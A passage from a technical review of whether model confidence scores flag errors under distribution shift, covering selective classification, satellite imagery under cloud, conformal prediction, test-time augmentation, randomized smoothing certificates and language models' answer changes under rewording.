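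$$\Delta(c) = \min\!\left(1, \frac{a}{c}\right) - \mathrm{acc}_c$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_c$ is the accuracy among accepted predictions. If fog lowers accuracy to 60% and the system accepts 80% of its predictions, the limit is 0.75. If 66% of the accepted predictions are right, the gap is 0.09. With a random ordering, 60% would be right and the gap would be 0.15.

Their bound on this gap includes five sources of error: ambiguous labels, the classifier's limited capacity, ranking errors, sampling noise, and a remainder that includes distribution shift. The ranking error is the average probability of being right over the best possible selection, minus the average over the actual selection.

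They tested the effect of shift on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. The gap widened as the shift grew, because the networks became confidently wrong. They recommend adapting the model to the new data or reweighting the training examples to address shift. The experiments are also part of Rabanser's thesis.

Recalibrating on labeled foggy images would be a more limited remedy. It would let an engineer choose a suitable threshold for fog but, as on clean images, would do little to improve the ranking.

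### Satellite images under cloud

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested both requirements on satellite and aerial images. They used 16 encoders (networks that turn an image into features): eight from models trained on satellite or aerial imagery, seven from models trained on everyday photographs, and one with random features as a baseline. They left each encoder unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its features, using clean images from four datasets. They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images, at five levels of severity.

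The table gives averages over the 16 encoders. Almost all of them were overconfident under shift, so adding accuracy and calibration error gives a rough upper estimate of average confidence.

| Condition | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
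| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Sensor noise, severity 3 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Sensor noise, severity 5 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Confidence fell, but much less than accuracy. Between cloud severities 3 and 5, the classifiers lost more than half of their remaining accuracy, while their estimated average confidence fell only from 0.69 to 0.65. At severity 5 the simulated cloud covers the whole image, so the correct label may be unrecoverable and the change is hardly a natural variation. Even so, confidence should be lowest when the image shows only cloud.

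To test how well confidence ranked predictions, Lehmann and colleagues removed the least confident 10% and measured how much accuracy improved. The gain shrank toward zero as severity rose. It became slightly negative for four encoders: the random-feature baseline under cloud and three of the satellite models under sensor noise. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that a system can't avoid these errors by deferring its least confident predictions.

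The shrinking gain is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gain would shrink even if the scores ranked predictions perfectly. Declining 10% of predictions can raise accuracy from $a$ to at most $a/0.9$, a gain of $a/9$. The gain is therefore at most 0.093 on clean images, 0.038 at cloud severity 3, where two thirds of the predictions are wrong, and 0.009 at the highest level of sensor noise.

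Excess AURC, the gap $\Delta(c)$ averaged over all coverages, is more informative. It rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at cloud severity 3 and 0.201 at severity 5. A random ordering at accuracy $a$ has an excess AURC of $-a \ln a$, which is about 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28 at the three average accuracies. The measured values were therefore about a quarter, a half and 70% of the random ones. These shares are rough and probably too low, since accuracy varied between encoders and datasets. The ranking clearly got worse under cloud, but at severity 3 confidence probably still contained some information about errors.

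### Confident errors and rigid features

Lehmann and colleagues also counted the errors that are most important for an alarm to catch. They measured how far corruption moved each image's features, which they call drift, and counted only wrong predictions with confidence above 0.9 on images with above-median drift. These made up 9.9% of test samples on average across 15 encoders, not counting the random-feature baseline. Only half of the images can have above-median drift, so about one in five of those images received a confident wrong prediction.

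The share was about 14% for the satellite models and 6% for the others. The satellite models' features changed less under corruption, but their classifiers lost about as much accuracy. Lehmann and colleagues suggest this explains the difference, because confidence barely changes when the features barely change, even if the information needed for the right answer is gone.

The evidence for this mechanism is correlational, and one satellite model, Panopticon, contradicts a simple version of it. Its features were among the more rigid, but only 3% of its predictions were confident errors of this kind. The satellite and general models also differed in architecture, size and training recipe. Even so, the proposed mechanism suggests that training features to be insensitive to fog can help the network keep its answer but may also keep its confidence high when the answer is wrong.

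Three common remedies didn't solve the problem. Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images per dataset, left the satellite models' calibration error at cloud severity 3 almost unchanged (0.403, compared with 0.400 without it). Averaging five classifiers helped some encoders but was unreliable. For the satellite model Prithvi, it lowered the calibration error by 0.026 at severity 3 but raised it by 0.027 at severity 5. The five classifiers shared one encoder, so they could differ much less than the separately trained networks in the 2019 benchmark. A Gaussian-process classifier roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

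The study doesn't cover rotation or shifts in position, and none of its encoders was retrained for the task. It therefore shows how badly recomputed confidence can fail, but not how often it fails under the variations that Zhong and colleagues used for their image classifiers.

### When confidence changes but the prediction doesn't

An alarm can also fail by going off needlessly. Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, studied three detectors that find screws for a robot that takes laptops apart. They used an evolutionary search to place a soft-edged patch of changed color on each image. The search tried to lower the detector's confidence and the accuracy of its bounding boxes while keeping the patch small and faint. Among the patches that caused no failure, Isaku and colleagues measured how far confidence moved from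 its original value:

| Detector's training data | Patches that caused a failure | Confidence change above 0.05, among the rest | Change above 0.10, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black screws only | 26.3% | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Screws and other objects | 23.3% | 9.8% | 2.6% |
| Extended with screw fixtures | 10.4% | 0.9% | 0.02% |

A confidence score can be quite stable in one detector and fairly unstable in another that does a similar job. The detector with the most stable score also failed least often, but three detectors are too few to establish a pattern.

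Isaku and colleagues treat changes above 0.05 as violations of expected behavior. Whether such a change is a fault depends on the system's acceptance threshold and the reason for the change. A fall from 0.95 to 0.88 has no effect on a system that accepts everything above 0.8. Lower confidence is desirable if the patch has brought the detector close to a mistake. Distinguishing useful warnings from needless ones would require comparing these changes with those for patches that did cause failures, which the stability figures exclude.

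The figures also don't estimate how much ordinary lighting or wear would change confidence. The search looked for damaging patches, and randomly chosen patches within the same limits caused far fewer failures (9.9%, 6.4% and 1.5%). But the images came from the detectors' own training sets, so confidence might be less stable on new laptops.

### What a guarantee needs

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, examine what this guarantee is worth when nobody knows how the inputs have changed. The standard procedure has four steps:

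1. Choose a measure of how badly a label fits an input, such as one minus the network's probability for that label.
2. Compute it for the correct labels of $n$ labeled calibration inputs.
3. Sort the results and take the value at position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$ as the cutoff, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate.
4. For a new input, return every label whose value is no higher than the cutoff.

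With 99 calibration images and $\alpha = 0.1$, the cutoff is the 90th smallest value. If it is 0.7, every label with a probability of at least 0.3 enters the set. A picture with probabilities of 0.84 for bird and 0.11 for airplane gets the set {bird}, and one with 0.5 for deer and 0.4 for horse gets {deer, horse}.

The prediction set contains the right label at least 90% of the time, even if the network is poor, if the calibration inputs and the new input come from the same population. A camera used in fog therefore needs to be calibrated on labeled images from the same foggy conditions, because calibrating on clean images doesn't guarantee 90% coverage in fog.

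Even with the right calibration data, the 90% is only an average over the population. If 90% of images are clear and 10% are foggy, the sets could contain the right label for 98% of the clear images and 18% of the foggy ones, and the average would still be 90%. Zhou and colleagues therefore train a second model, the audit model, to estimate the probability that the original network is right about a given input. This probability is the target $\eta_h(x)$ introduced earlier, but defined on the population the network now faces. They use part of the new labeled data to train the audit model and the rest to compute the cutoff.

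With two classes, the audit model's estimate can replace the network's own probabilities. If the network gives a tissue image a 0.98 probability of tumor but the audit model estimates a 0.6 probability that tumor is correct, the procedure uses 0.6 for tumor and 0.4 for no tumor, and the prediction set is more likely to contain both labels.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on Camelyon17, with a network trained on images from one hospital and a target population in which 10% of the images came from another. With 200 to 2,000 labeled images, every method reached 90% coverage on average. But standard conformal sets contained the right label too rarely on images where the network was unreliable, and so did sets based on a form of temperature scaling fitted to the new data. The audited sets did better on those images and were about as small on average.

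A second version of the method also guarantees coverage within groups of inputs that the audit model considers reliable or unreliable. How far this guarantee extends to the truly reliable and unreliable groups depends on the audit model's mistakes. For any such group, coverage is at least

$$1 - \alpha - \frac{(1+\alpha)\,\Pr(\text{wrong group})}{\Pr(\text{group})}.$$

If truly unreliable images make up 20% of the population and the audit model assigns 2% of all images to the wrong group, coverage among the unreliable images is at least $0.9 - 1.1 \times 0.02/0.2 = 0.79$. If the model assigns 10% to the wrong group, the bound drops to 0.35. The method needs labels from after the shift, and new ones if conditions change again, but it doesn't need a description of the shift.

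### Alarm or forecast?

A low confidence score on a changed input can be enough of a warning if the decision is made after that input arrives. The laptop robot, for example, can photograph a screw again just before reaching for it and stop if the new image gets a low score. An engineer who must decide whether a detector is fit for a foggy harbor, but has only clear pictures, needs to predict how the detector will perform in fog.

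The 2019 benchmark, the selective-classification experiments and the satellite study all compute confidence on the changed input, so they provide evidence about how confidence works as an alarm. The conformal guarantee also applies to the input as it arrives, and a prediction set that contains the right label for one image does not imply that the set for a tilted copy will. CANARY's small gains on corrupted images are also evidence about the alarm, but Gogulapati tested ShiftGuard only on unaltered images. The robotics figures describe how stable a score is while the prediction stays the same, which affects the number of false alarms.

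If confidence reliably fell in fog, a system could decline the foggy pictures it would get wrong. That would make the 2021 claim less important in practice but wouldn't refute it, because confidence on the clear pictures could still be 0.98 for robust and fragile images alike. If confidence instead failed to flag errors on changed images, confidence on the originals might still help predict them. Wei and colleagues found that MSP on original images predicted later failures better than chance under mild recapture conditions. The feature drift that Lehmann and colleagues measured can't be used directly to flag or predict errors, because computing it requires both the clean image and its corrupted copy.

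Ovadia and colleagues and Lehmann and colleagues both had clean and altered versions of the same test images. Researchers could use these data to test whether a network's confidence on a clean image predicts its errors on altered copies, by ranking the clean images by confidence and counting how many of their altered copies the network gets wrong.

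## Can an estimator test natural variations directly, and what does that add?

Test-time augmentation makes altered copies of a single clear photograph, runs the network on each one, and combines the outputs. It began as a way to make predictions more accurate, but the same outputs can also supply a confidence score that reflects how the network handles natural variations.

Bahat and Shakhnarovich built such a score in *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation* (2020), a revision of work they first released in 2018. The objection by Zhong and colleagues may apply to the seven works they cite, but not to every confidence estimator that existed at the time.

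### Averaging over transformed copies

A network's ordinary accuracy is its share of right answers over many different pictures. Bahat and Shakhnarovich want its accuracy on many pictures of one particular scene, taken from different angles and in different light. In use there is only one picture and no label, so they substitute transformed copies for the missing pictures and the network's own probabilities for the missing label:

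1. Run the network on the original image and note the predicted class $\hat y$.
2. Make copies that are, for example, mirrored, shifted, slightly rotated or brightened.
3. Run the network on each copy.
4. Average the probability of $\hat y$ over the original and the copies.

With $m$ copies, and $t_0$ standing for no change, the confidence is

$$r(x) = \frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{i=0}^{m} p_{\hat y}\big(t_i(x)\big).$$

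Suppose the network gives a photograph a probability of 0.90 for bird, and gives four altered copies 0.85, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.20. The MSP is 0.90, but the average over all five images is 0.67. Averaging this way needs no training and no access to the inside of the network.

Bahat and Shakhnarovich report a ranking score based on the risk-coverage curve. Its values match AUROC times 100 in their appendix, so 50 is chance and 100 is perfect:

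| Data | Network | Accuracy | MSP | Average over copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | VGG-8 | 89.6% | 69.0 | 83.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-8 | 93.8% | 93.0 | 94.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-8 | 74.4% | 86.8 | 88.1 |
| STL-10 (ten classes of larger photographs) | Wide ResNet | 89.1% | 91.7 | 93.0 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 84.9 | 86.3 |
| ImageNet | ResNeXt | 79.3% | 86.2 | 87.3 |

Most of the gains are between one and one and a half points, but the gain on SVHN is larger. With averaging, a system that tolerates a 1% error rate could accept 56% of the SVHN images instead of 17%. For ResNeXt on ImageNet, averaging added only 1.7 percentage points of coverage at the same error rate. MSP ranked errors unusually badly on SVHN, so the large gain there may be due more to that network than to averaging.

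Averaging over copies also helped an ensemble of five Wide ResNets on STL-10, which scored 93.2 with the copies and 92.2 with the original images alone. Varying the input therefore added to the benefit of varying the weights.

### Choosing the transformations

Bahat and Shakhnarovich tried the transformations one at a time to see which suit which data, using the MSP of the transformed image as the confidence in the original prediction. Mirroring the house numbers in SVHN lowered the ranking score from 68.1 to 38.6, which is worse than chance. Mirroring made almost no difference on CIFAR-100 (85.8 to 85.3), where a mirrored object still belongs to the same class. Swapping the color channels hardly changed the score on SVHN but lowered it to 63.4 on CIFAR-100.

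They then chose a set of transformations for each dataset by testing on a small labeled subset. This selects copies that help find errors, whether or not a camera would produce them. The SVHN set consists of shifts, including one of 14 pixels to the right and 14 up in an image only 32 pixels wide. Using the averaged output to classify the images as well lowered SVHN accuracy from 89.6% to 76.6%, so the shifts evidently damaged many of the digits. Accuracy on the other datasets improved slightly. The largest gain in confidence estimation was on SVHN, so it came from transformations that hardly count as natural variations.

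How a network was trained also affects which variations are useful to test. Bahat and Shakhnarovich trained one STL-10 network with mirrored images and another without. Adding a mirrored copy at test time raised the ranking score by 0.25 points for the first network and 1.39 for the second. If training has already taught a network to treat an image and its mirrored copy alike, its output on the copy contains less new information.

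Altered copies can also help engineers decide which images people should label. *A3Rank* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looks for errors that a network makes with enough confidence to pass a threshold. It makes 20 copies of each image with snow, frost, fog or changed brightness, and lowers the image's score when the network labels the copies differently from the original. In the paper's example, a network labels an image "bird" with a confidence of 0.95. It labels two of the four copies shown "cat", one "bird" and one as a third class. The score drops to −1.19, which moves the image toward the front of the queue for labeling.

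Among images with a confidence above 0.9, A3Rank found about four times as many errors as the best rival. However, the comparison favors A3Rank because some rivals rank the least confident images first, and so use the labeling budget on images that the threshold would have rejected anyway. On CIFAR-10, the first tenth of one such ranking contained no errors with confidence above 0.9. All the tests used the same architecture, a ResNet-20.

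### When consistency repeats what confidence already shows

Kalita and Singh report much less encouraging results. Their Decision Consistency Framework applies six mild changes to an image: a 2-degree rotation, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Label stability is the share of the changed copies that keep the original prediction, which is neighbor consistency for this set of changes. The full consistency score is the average of label stability and one minus the mean change in MSP. If five of six copies keep the label and MSP changes by 0.06 on average, the score is (0.83 + 0.94)/2, or about 0.89.

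The 201 evaluations covered three collections of natural images and one of retinal scans. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors on clean images. "Frozen" networks kept features learned on ImageNet and received a new last layer.

| Networks | MSP | Consistency score | Label stability | Average probability over copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 | Not reported |
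| Frozen vision transformers | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 | Not reported |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 | 0.939 |
| Mixed collection of 13 frozen networks | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 | 0.865 |

The consistency score did worse than MSP in every group, although it took seven passes instead of one. Among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, barely better than chance.

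Kalita and Singh explain this with an inequality. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the logits when the image is altered. The label can change only if

$$\text{margin} \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|.$$

The label can change only if the fall in the top logit plus the rise in a rival closes the gap between them. A change of a given length reduces the gap most when it is split equally between the two logits, which is where the $\sqrt{2}$ comes from. For example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 have a margin of 3. Changing them to 2.5, 2.5 and 0 produces a tie with a change of length 2.12, and no shorter change can alter the prediction.

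Because the clean logits already contain the margin, label stability can add information about errors only if right and wrong predictions with the same clean logits tend to move by different amounts. To test this, Kalita and Singh sorted the images in each of 84 runs into ten groups by margin and measured how well the size of the movement separated right from wrong predictions within each group. The average AUROC was 0.515. Adding the movement and label stability to a model that already used the margin raised its AUROC by only 0.003.

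They conclude that the margin largely determines which predictions flip. The within-group test is good evidence that stability adds little information about correctness, but the evidence about what determines a flip is weaker. The rank correlation between margin and label stability averaged 0.55, which leaves room for other influences. However, a score with only seven possible values produces many ties, so the correlation can't be perfect.

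### Noise is different

Consistency did help when the image was already noisy. Kalita and Singh tested the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted images, and the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 AUROC on four kinds of noise. It did worse than the margin on blurred images, and about the same or worse on weather and digital corruptions.

Noise inflated confidence more than any other corruption, with average confidence exceeding accuracy by 0.38. Blurring a noisy image removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on it. A score based on the blurred copy alone had an AUROC of 0.878 on noisy images, compared with 0.753 for the margin.

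This is hard to exploit without knowing that the images are noisy. Kalita and Singh trained a model to combine consistency with confidence. Consistency improved error detection under noise by 0.009 when the model was trained on clean images, by 0.002 when it was trained on every family of corruption except noise, and by 0.067 when the training data included other kinds of noise. Such a model could be used with a camera whose sensor is known to be noisy, but it would be of little use for detecting errors under an unexpected change.

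Adversarial attacks also inflate confidence. For an attack not designed to evade the detector, the consistency score separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for MSP. An attacker who also optimized for stability could evade detection, but then seldom changed the prediction.

### Stable but wrong

The retinal scans show what consistency can't detect. The frozen convolutional networks classified only 62% to 65% of them correctly, yet 91% to 93% of the altered copies kept their labels. (The 2-degree rotation left these 28-pixel images unchanged, so only five of the six changes could have any effect.)

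Kalita and Singh trace part of the problem to class frequencies. Scans of drusen, deposits under the retina, made up 8% of the training set and a quarter of the test set. One network recognized only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other answers. Correcting the outputs for the class frequencies reduced the average gap between accuracy and consistency by about 40%. Retraining the networks more thoroughly didn't remove the gap either.

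Removing 98% of the training pictures of birds and cats produced the same effect on CIFAR-10. The network then recognized 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, but its label stability on them was still 0.82.

If a model misclassifies an image and gives all its varied copies the same wrong label, the image is still a weak point even though the prediction is stable, and testing more copies only makes the wrong answer look more reliable.

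### Averages and votes

Bahat and Shakhnarovich report that altered copies improve confidence estimates, and Kalita and Singh report that they mostly don't. Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate averaging from voting. Kalita and Singh also tried averaging probabilities over mirrored and slightly shifted copies. For the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939, a gain similar to Bahat and Shakhnarovich's on the same dataset. Kalita and Singh had predicted that no score of this kind would beat MSP. In the collection of 13 frozen networks, though, averaging only matched MSP.

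A vote discards how close each decision was. The bird photograph above had an average of 0.67, and if 0.20 is the only copy where another class wins, three of its four copies keep the label. Another photograph with probabilities of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.40 can have the same vote, but its average is 0.80. Kalita and Singh suggest that averaging can improve the estimated probability that the prediction is right, whereas agreement only repeats, with more noise, the information already in the clean output.

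The average constrains the vote, because the original class has a probability of at most 0.5 whenever another class wins. If a share $f$ of the images in the average have changed label, then $r(x) \le 1 - f/2$, and so $f \le 2(1 - r(x))$. An average of 0.95 therefore means that at most 10% of them changed. A low average doesn't mean that many labels changed, since a two-class network that gives the original class a probability of 0.55 on every copy has an average of only 0.55 but never changes its answer.

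### Predicting errors and predicting robustness

Both papers mainly test whether a score finds errors on the original images. At a fixed margin, the amount of movement gave almost no information about whether the prediction was right. But by the inequality from Kalita and Singh, movement directly affects whether the prediction survives when the image is altered. With a margin of 3, a movement of length 1 can't change the label, but a movement of length 5 may.

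In the frozen convolutional networks, movement was almost uncorrelated with margin (−0.02). The margin therefore indicates how much movement a prediction can withstand, but not how much an alteration will cause. Running the network on altered copies of the input shows how much movement they cause. This is consistent with the recapture study by Wei, Zhang and colleagues, in which averaging over corrupted copies predicted later failures much better than MSP did, even among confident predictions.

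The best strength of alteration also seems to differ between the two tasks. When Kalita and Singh made all six changes stronger, the AUROC of the consistency score for finding errors fell from 0.903 to 0.755. In the recapture study, the stronger set of changes was more useful. This may be because strong changes also overturn many correct predictions. That makes existing errors harder to find, but it is what an engineer needs to know if future photographs will differ from the original just as strongly. The two studies used different scores, so this comparison is only suggestive.

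### What a sample of neighbors can guarantee

Suppose an image has a true neighbor consistency of $q$, and we draw $n$ neighbors at random. The probability that all of them keep the original label is $q^n$. If all of them do, we can rule out, at the 95% level, every $q$ for which this probability is below 0.05. That leaves the lower bound

$$q \ge 0.05^{1/n}.$$

DeepRobust-B draws 15 neighbors. If all 15 agree, the bound is 0.82. If 50 of 50 agree, it is 0.94, and a bound of 0.99 requires 299 neighbors that all agree. In a small sample, a single disagreement lowers the bound substantially, to 0.72 when 14 of 15 agree.

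A network with a consistency of 0.82 can still fail systematically. If the neighbors are rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, the remaining 18% could be an unbroken range of about 11 degrees in which the network is always wrong, so it would fail every time with a camera mounted at one of those angles.

The bound also assumes that the neighbors are independent random draws from the variations that matter. The fixed lists of transformations in the two papers do not meet this assumption, and agreement under rotation gives no bound on agreement under fog. Even at 95% confidence, an image with a consistency of 0.80 passes a test of 15 neighbors 3.5% of the time, so about 35 of 1,000 such images would look perfectly stable.

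Kalita and Singh also derive a guarantee that requires no altered copies of the new image. They take a set of unlabeled images, find the largest movement that the six changes cause in each, and multiply it by $\sqrt{2}$. They then use the conformal method to choose a high quantile of these values as the cutoff. They certify a new image if its margin exceeds this cutoff. At a permitted failure rate of 5%, they certified 23% of images, and about one in a thousand of those changed label.

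The formal guarantee is weaker than this record because it limits the share of all images that are both certified and unstable. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, only 1.2% of images received a certificate, so a limit of 5% would allow all of those images to be unstable. The guarantee also covers only the six changes and new images from the same population. Still, in this case the ordinary margin, with a suitable cutoff, does identify predictions that are robust to these mild changes.

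### Turning a vote into a certificate

A sample of neighbors bounds how often a prediction fails, but allows some neighbors to fail. Randomized smoothing rules out failure within a stated distance, by changing the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define a smoothed classifier that returns whichever class the original network chooses most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to the image. If the top class wins a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up a share $p_B$, the smoothed prediction can't change under any perturbation shorter than

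$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With two classes this simplifies to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the top class wins 90% of the votes, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof considers the worst possible network with that vote share. Moving the image by a distance $d$ also moves the cloud of noisy copies by $d$. Cohen and colleagues show that the vote share then falls the most if the network is linear, with its boundary at right angles to the movement. Even then, the share is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $d$ is less than $R$. For a linear network, $R$ equals the distance to the boundary.

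The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier. The original network may still change its answer inside the radius, so a system has to use the smoothed prediction to benefit from the guarantee.

Nobody can compute the vote shares exactly, so Cohen and colleagues use sampling to find a lower bound on $p_A$, much as in the calculation for neighbors. Certifying a large radius takes many samples. Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, a radius of $4\sigma$ at 99.9% confidence requires about 100,000 copies. They used that many, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. A smoothed prediction without a certificate used 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds.

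On ImageNet, 49% of test images were correctly classified with a certified radius of at least 0.5, and 12% with a radius of at least 3. A 2-degree rotation moved images much farther in the three collections of natural images that Kalita and Singh used, by an average of 15 to 51 on the same pixel scale and at a similar resolution. Certificates against small arbitrary changes therefore give almost no information about how a classifier handles a slight tilt of the camera.

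### Certificates for rotation and weather

The remedy is to randomize the transformation instead of the pixels. For example, an estimator can shift the image horizontally by random amounts drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. If 90% of the shifted copies get the same label, the two-class formula gives a radius of 3 × 1.28, or about 3.8 pixels. The smoothed prediction then stays the same under every horizontal shift shorter than that, however much the pixel values change.

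This calculation works because a shift of 2 pixels followed by one of 3 is a shift of 5, provided nothing is lost at the edge of the picture. Moving the image therefore moves the center of the random shifts. Rotations combine in the same way, except that each one interpolates between pixels, and a valid certificate must allow for the resulting errors. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) was among the first to extend smoothing to such transformations, and *TSS* (2020) developed a common framework for certifying several kinds. *GSmooth* (2022) notes that the early methods covered only simple transformations with convenient mathematical properties, and aims to extend certification to more complex ones.

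A certificate for rotation covers only rotation within a stated range, and fog would need a separate certificate. Standard smoothing is even narrower because it guarantees stability only under additive changes to the input (*Position*, 2025).

Newer work covers a wider range of variations but doesn't always keep the guarantee. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) combines predictions over synthesized viewpoints of a radar image. It reports better accuracy under adversarial attacks than standard smoothing with the same number of classifier runs, though it requires more computation overall. Accuracy under the attacks tested is not a guarantee, because a stronger attack might succeed.

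Computation time remains the main obstacle to certifying predictions while a system is running. *LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a rival method with deterministic guarantees, reports that smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes per image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) approximates the effect of the noise analytically and reports certification nearly ten times faster. With that speedup, an ImageNet image that took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds to certify would still take about 11 seconds on the same hardware.

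## Does confidence predict whether language models keep their answers under rewording?

Rewording a question tests a language model's robustness much as tilting a photograph tests an image model's. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's capital?" have the same correct answer, so a robust model should answer both alike. Testing whether confidence predicts this is harder than with images because there are several ways to get a confidence score from a language model, and the model can express the same answer in many ways.

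### Token probabilities, stated percentages and repeated samples

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using softmax to give every possible next token a probability. The simplest confidence score is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, it is 0.36. Long answers get low products, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.71 here. When a question has fixed options, they can score each option this way and apply softmax to the scores, which gives an MSP and a margin as in an image classifier.

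Another way to measure confidence is to prompt the model for a percentage. This doesn't require access to token probabilities, but the model generates the percentage as text, and it may not match the model's accuracy.

Researchers can also estimate confidence by drawing several answers to the same prompt, with each token chosen at random according to its probability. If eight of ten answers name Canberra, the confidence in that answer is 0.8. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as the same answer under this method, even though the model assigns each wording a separate probability.

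Repeated sampling keeps the prompt fixed, so it does not test rewording. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 under one wording of a question and 0.30 under another. Drawing a thousand samples with the first wording would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.95. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) therefore varies sampling and wording separately, using five settings for choosing tokens and 30 paraphrases of each question.

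### How often answers change

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on two benchmarks of factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH-500). Another language model wrote the paraphrases. The researchers discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original and checked automatically that the rest had the same meaning. They also removed randomness from the models' answers, so any change had to come from the wording.

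They report two measures of instability. The mismatch rate is the share of questions where the result for the original wording differs from the most common result over all wordings. The conflict rate is the share of questions where the wordings produce at least two different results. These are some of their figures:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Change with majority vote | Mismatch rate | Conflict rate |
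|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B, MATH-500 | 58.9% | −4.7 points | 23.3% | 27.1% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 0.0 | 23.1% | 39.2% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, GSM8K | 62.7% | −2.4 | 17.7% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | +0.1 | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | −0.4 | 3.1% | 15.1% |

Average accuracy hides most of this instability because the changes go in both directions. If rewording turns 10 of 100 answers from right to wrong and another 10 from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same but the mismatch rate is 20%. Average accuracy over paraphrases was usually within 5 points of the original accuracy and always within 7.3.

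On the factual questions, two different wrong answers count as the same result, so the figures understate how often the answers changed. Faulty paraphrases could inflate the figures. Human reviewers confirmed 92% to 98% of about 1,250 paraphrases, depending on the benchmark. If each question had five paraphrases and 4% of paraphrases were faulty, about 18% of questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase. That could explain some of GPT-4.1's conflicts on GSM8K, though Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks left their conclusions unchanged.

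Models' answers to multiple-choice questions are similarly unstable. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models five paraphrases of every question in six benchmarks. On average, a model gave two or more different answers to 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. This share grew with each added paraphrase, so such figures are comparable only between studies that use the same number of versions of each question.

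They also found that a model can be very consistent without being accurate. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51). Among larger models, the correlation was +0.79. Four of the weakest models had the same accuracy as each other on each of the six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%, as we would expect if they all chose the same option number every time. That would make their answers perfectly consistent but useless.

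### How much of the change comes from scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers grade answers. One common method takes the option with the highest probability, regardless of what the model would write. Another marks an answer wrong unless it appears in a fixed format. Under either method, a change in the instructions can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

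The study tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates that varied the instructions and the answer format but left the questions alone. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates when answers were scored using option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a second language model judged whether each answer had the right meaning, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

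Other work also suggests that option probabilities depend heavily on wording. In an example from *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), changing the correct answer from "devoted" to "dedicated" raised its probability from 0.04 to 0.94. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) rewrote the answer options and found that the model had chosen some correct answers only because their wording suited it and had rejected others because their wording was unnatural. Confidence scores based on token probabilities have the same problem, since a low score may reflect awkward wording rather than doubt about the content.

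However, better scoring doesn't remove the instability. Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Whether the answer was correct varied across templates for 27% of the questions overall, and for 48% of those from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

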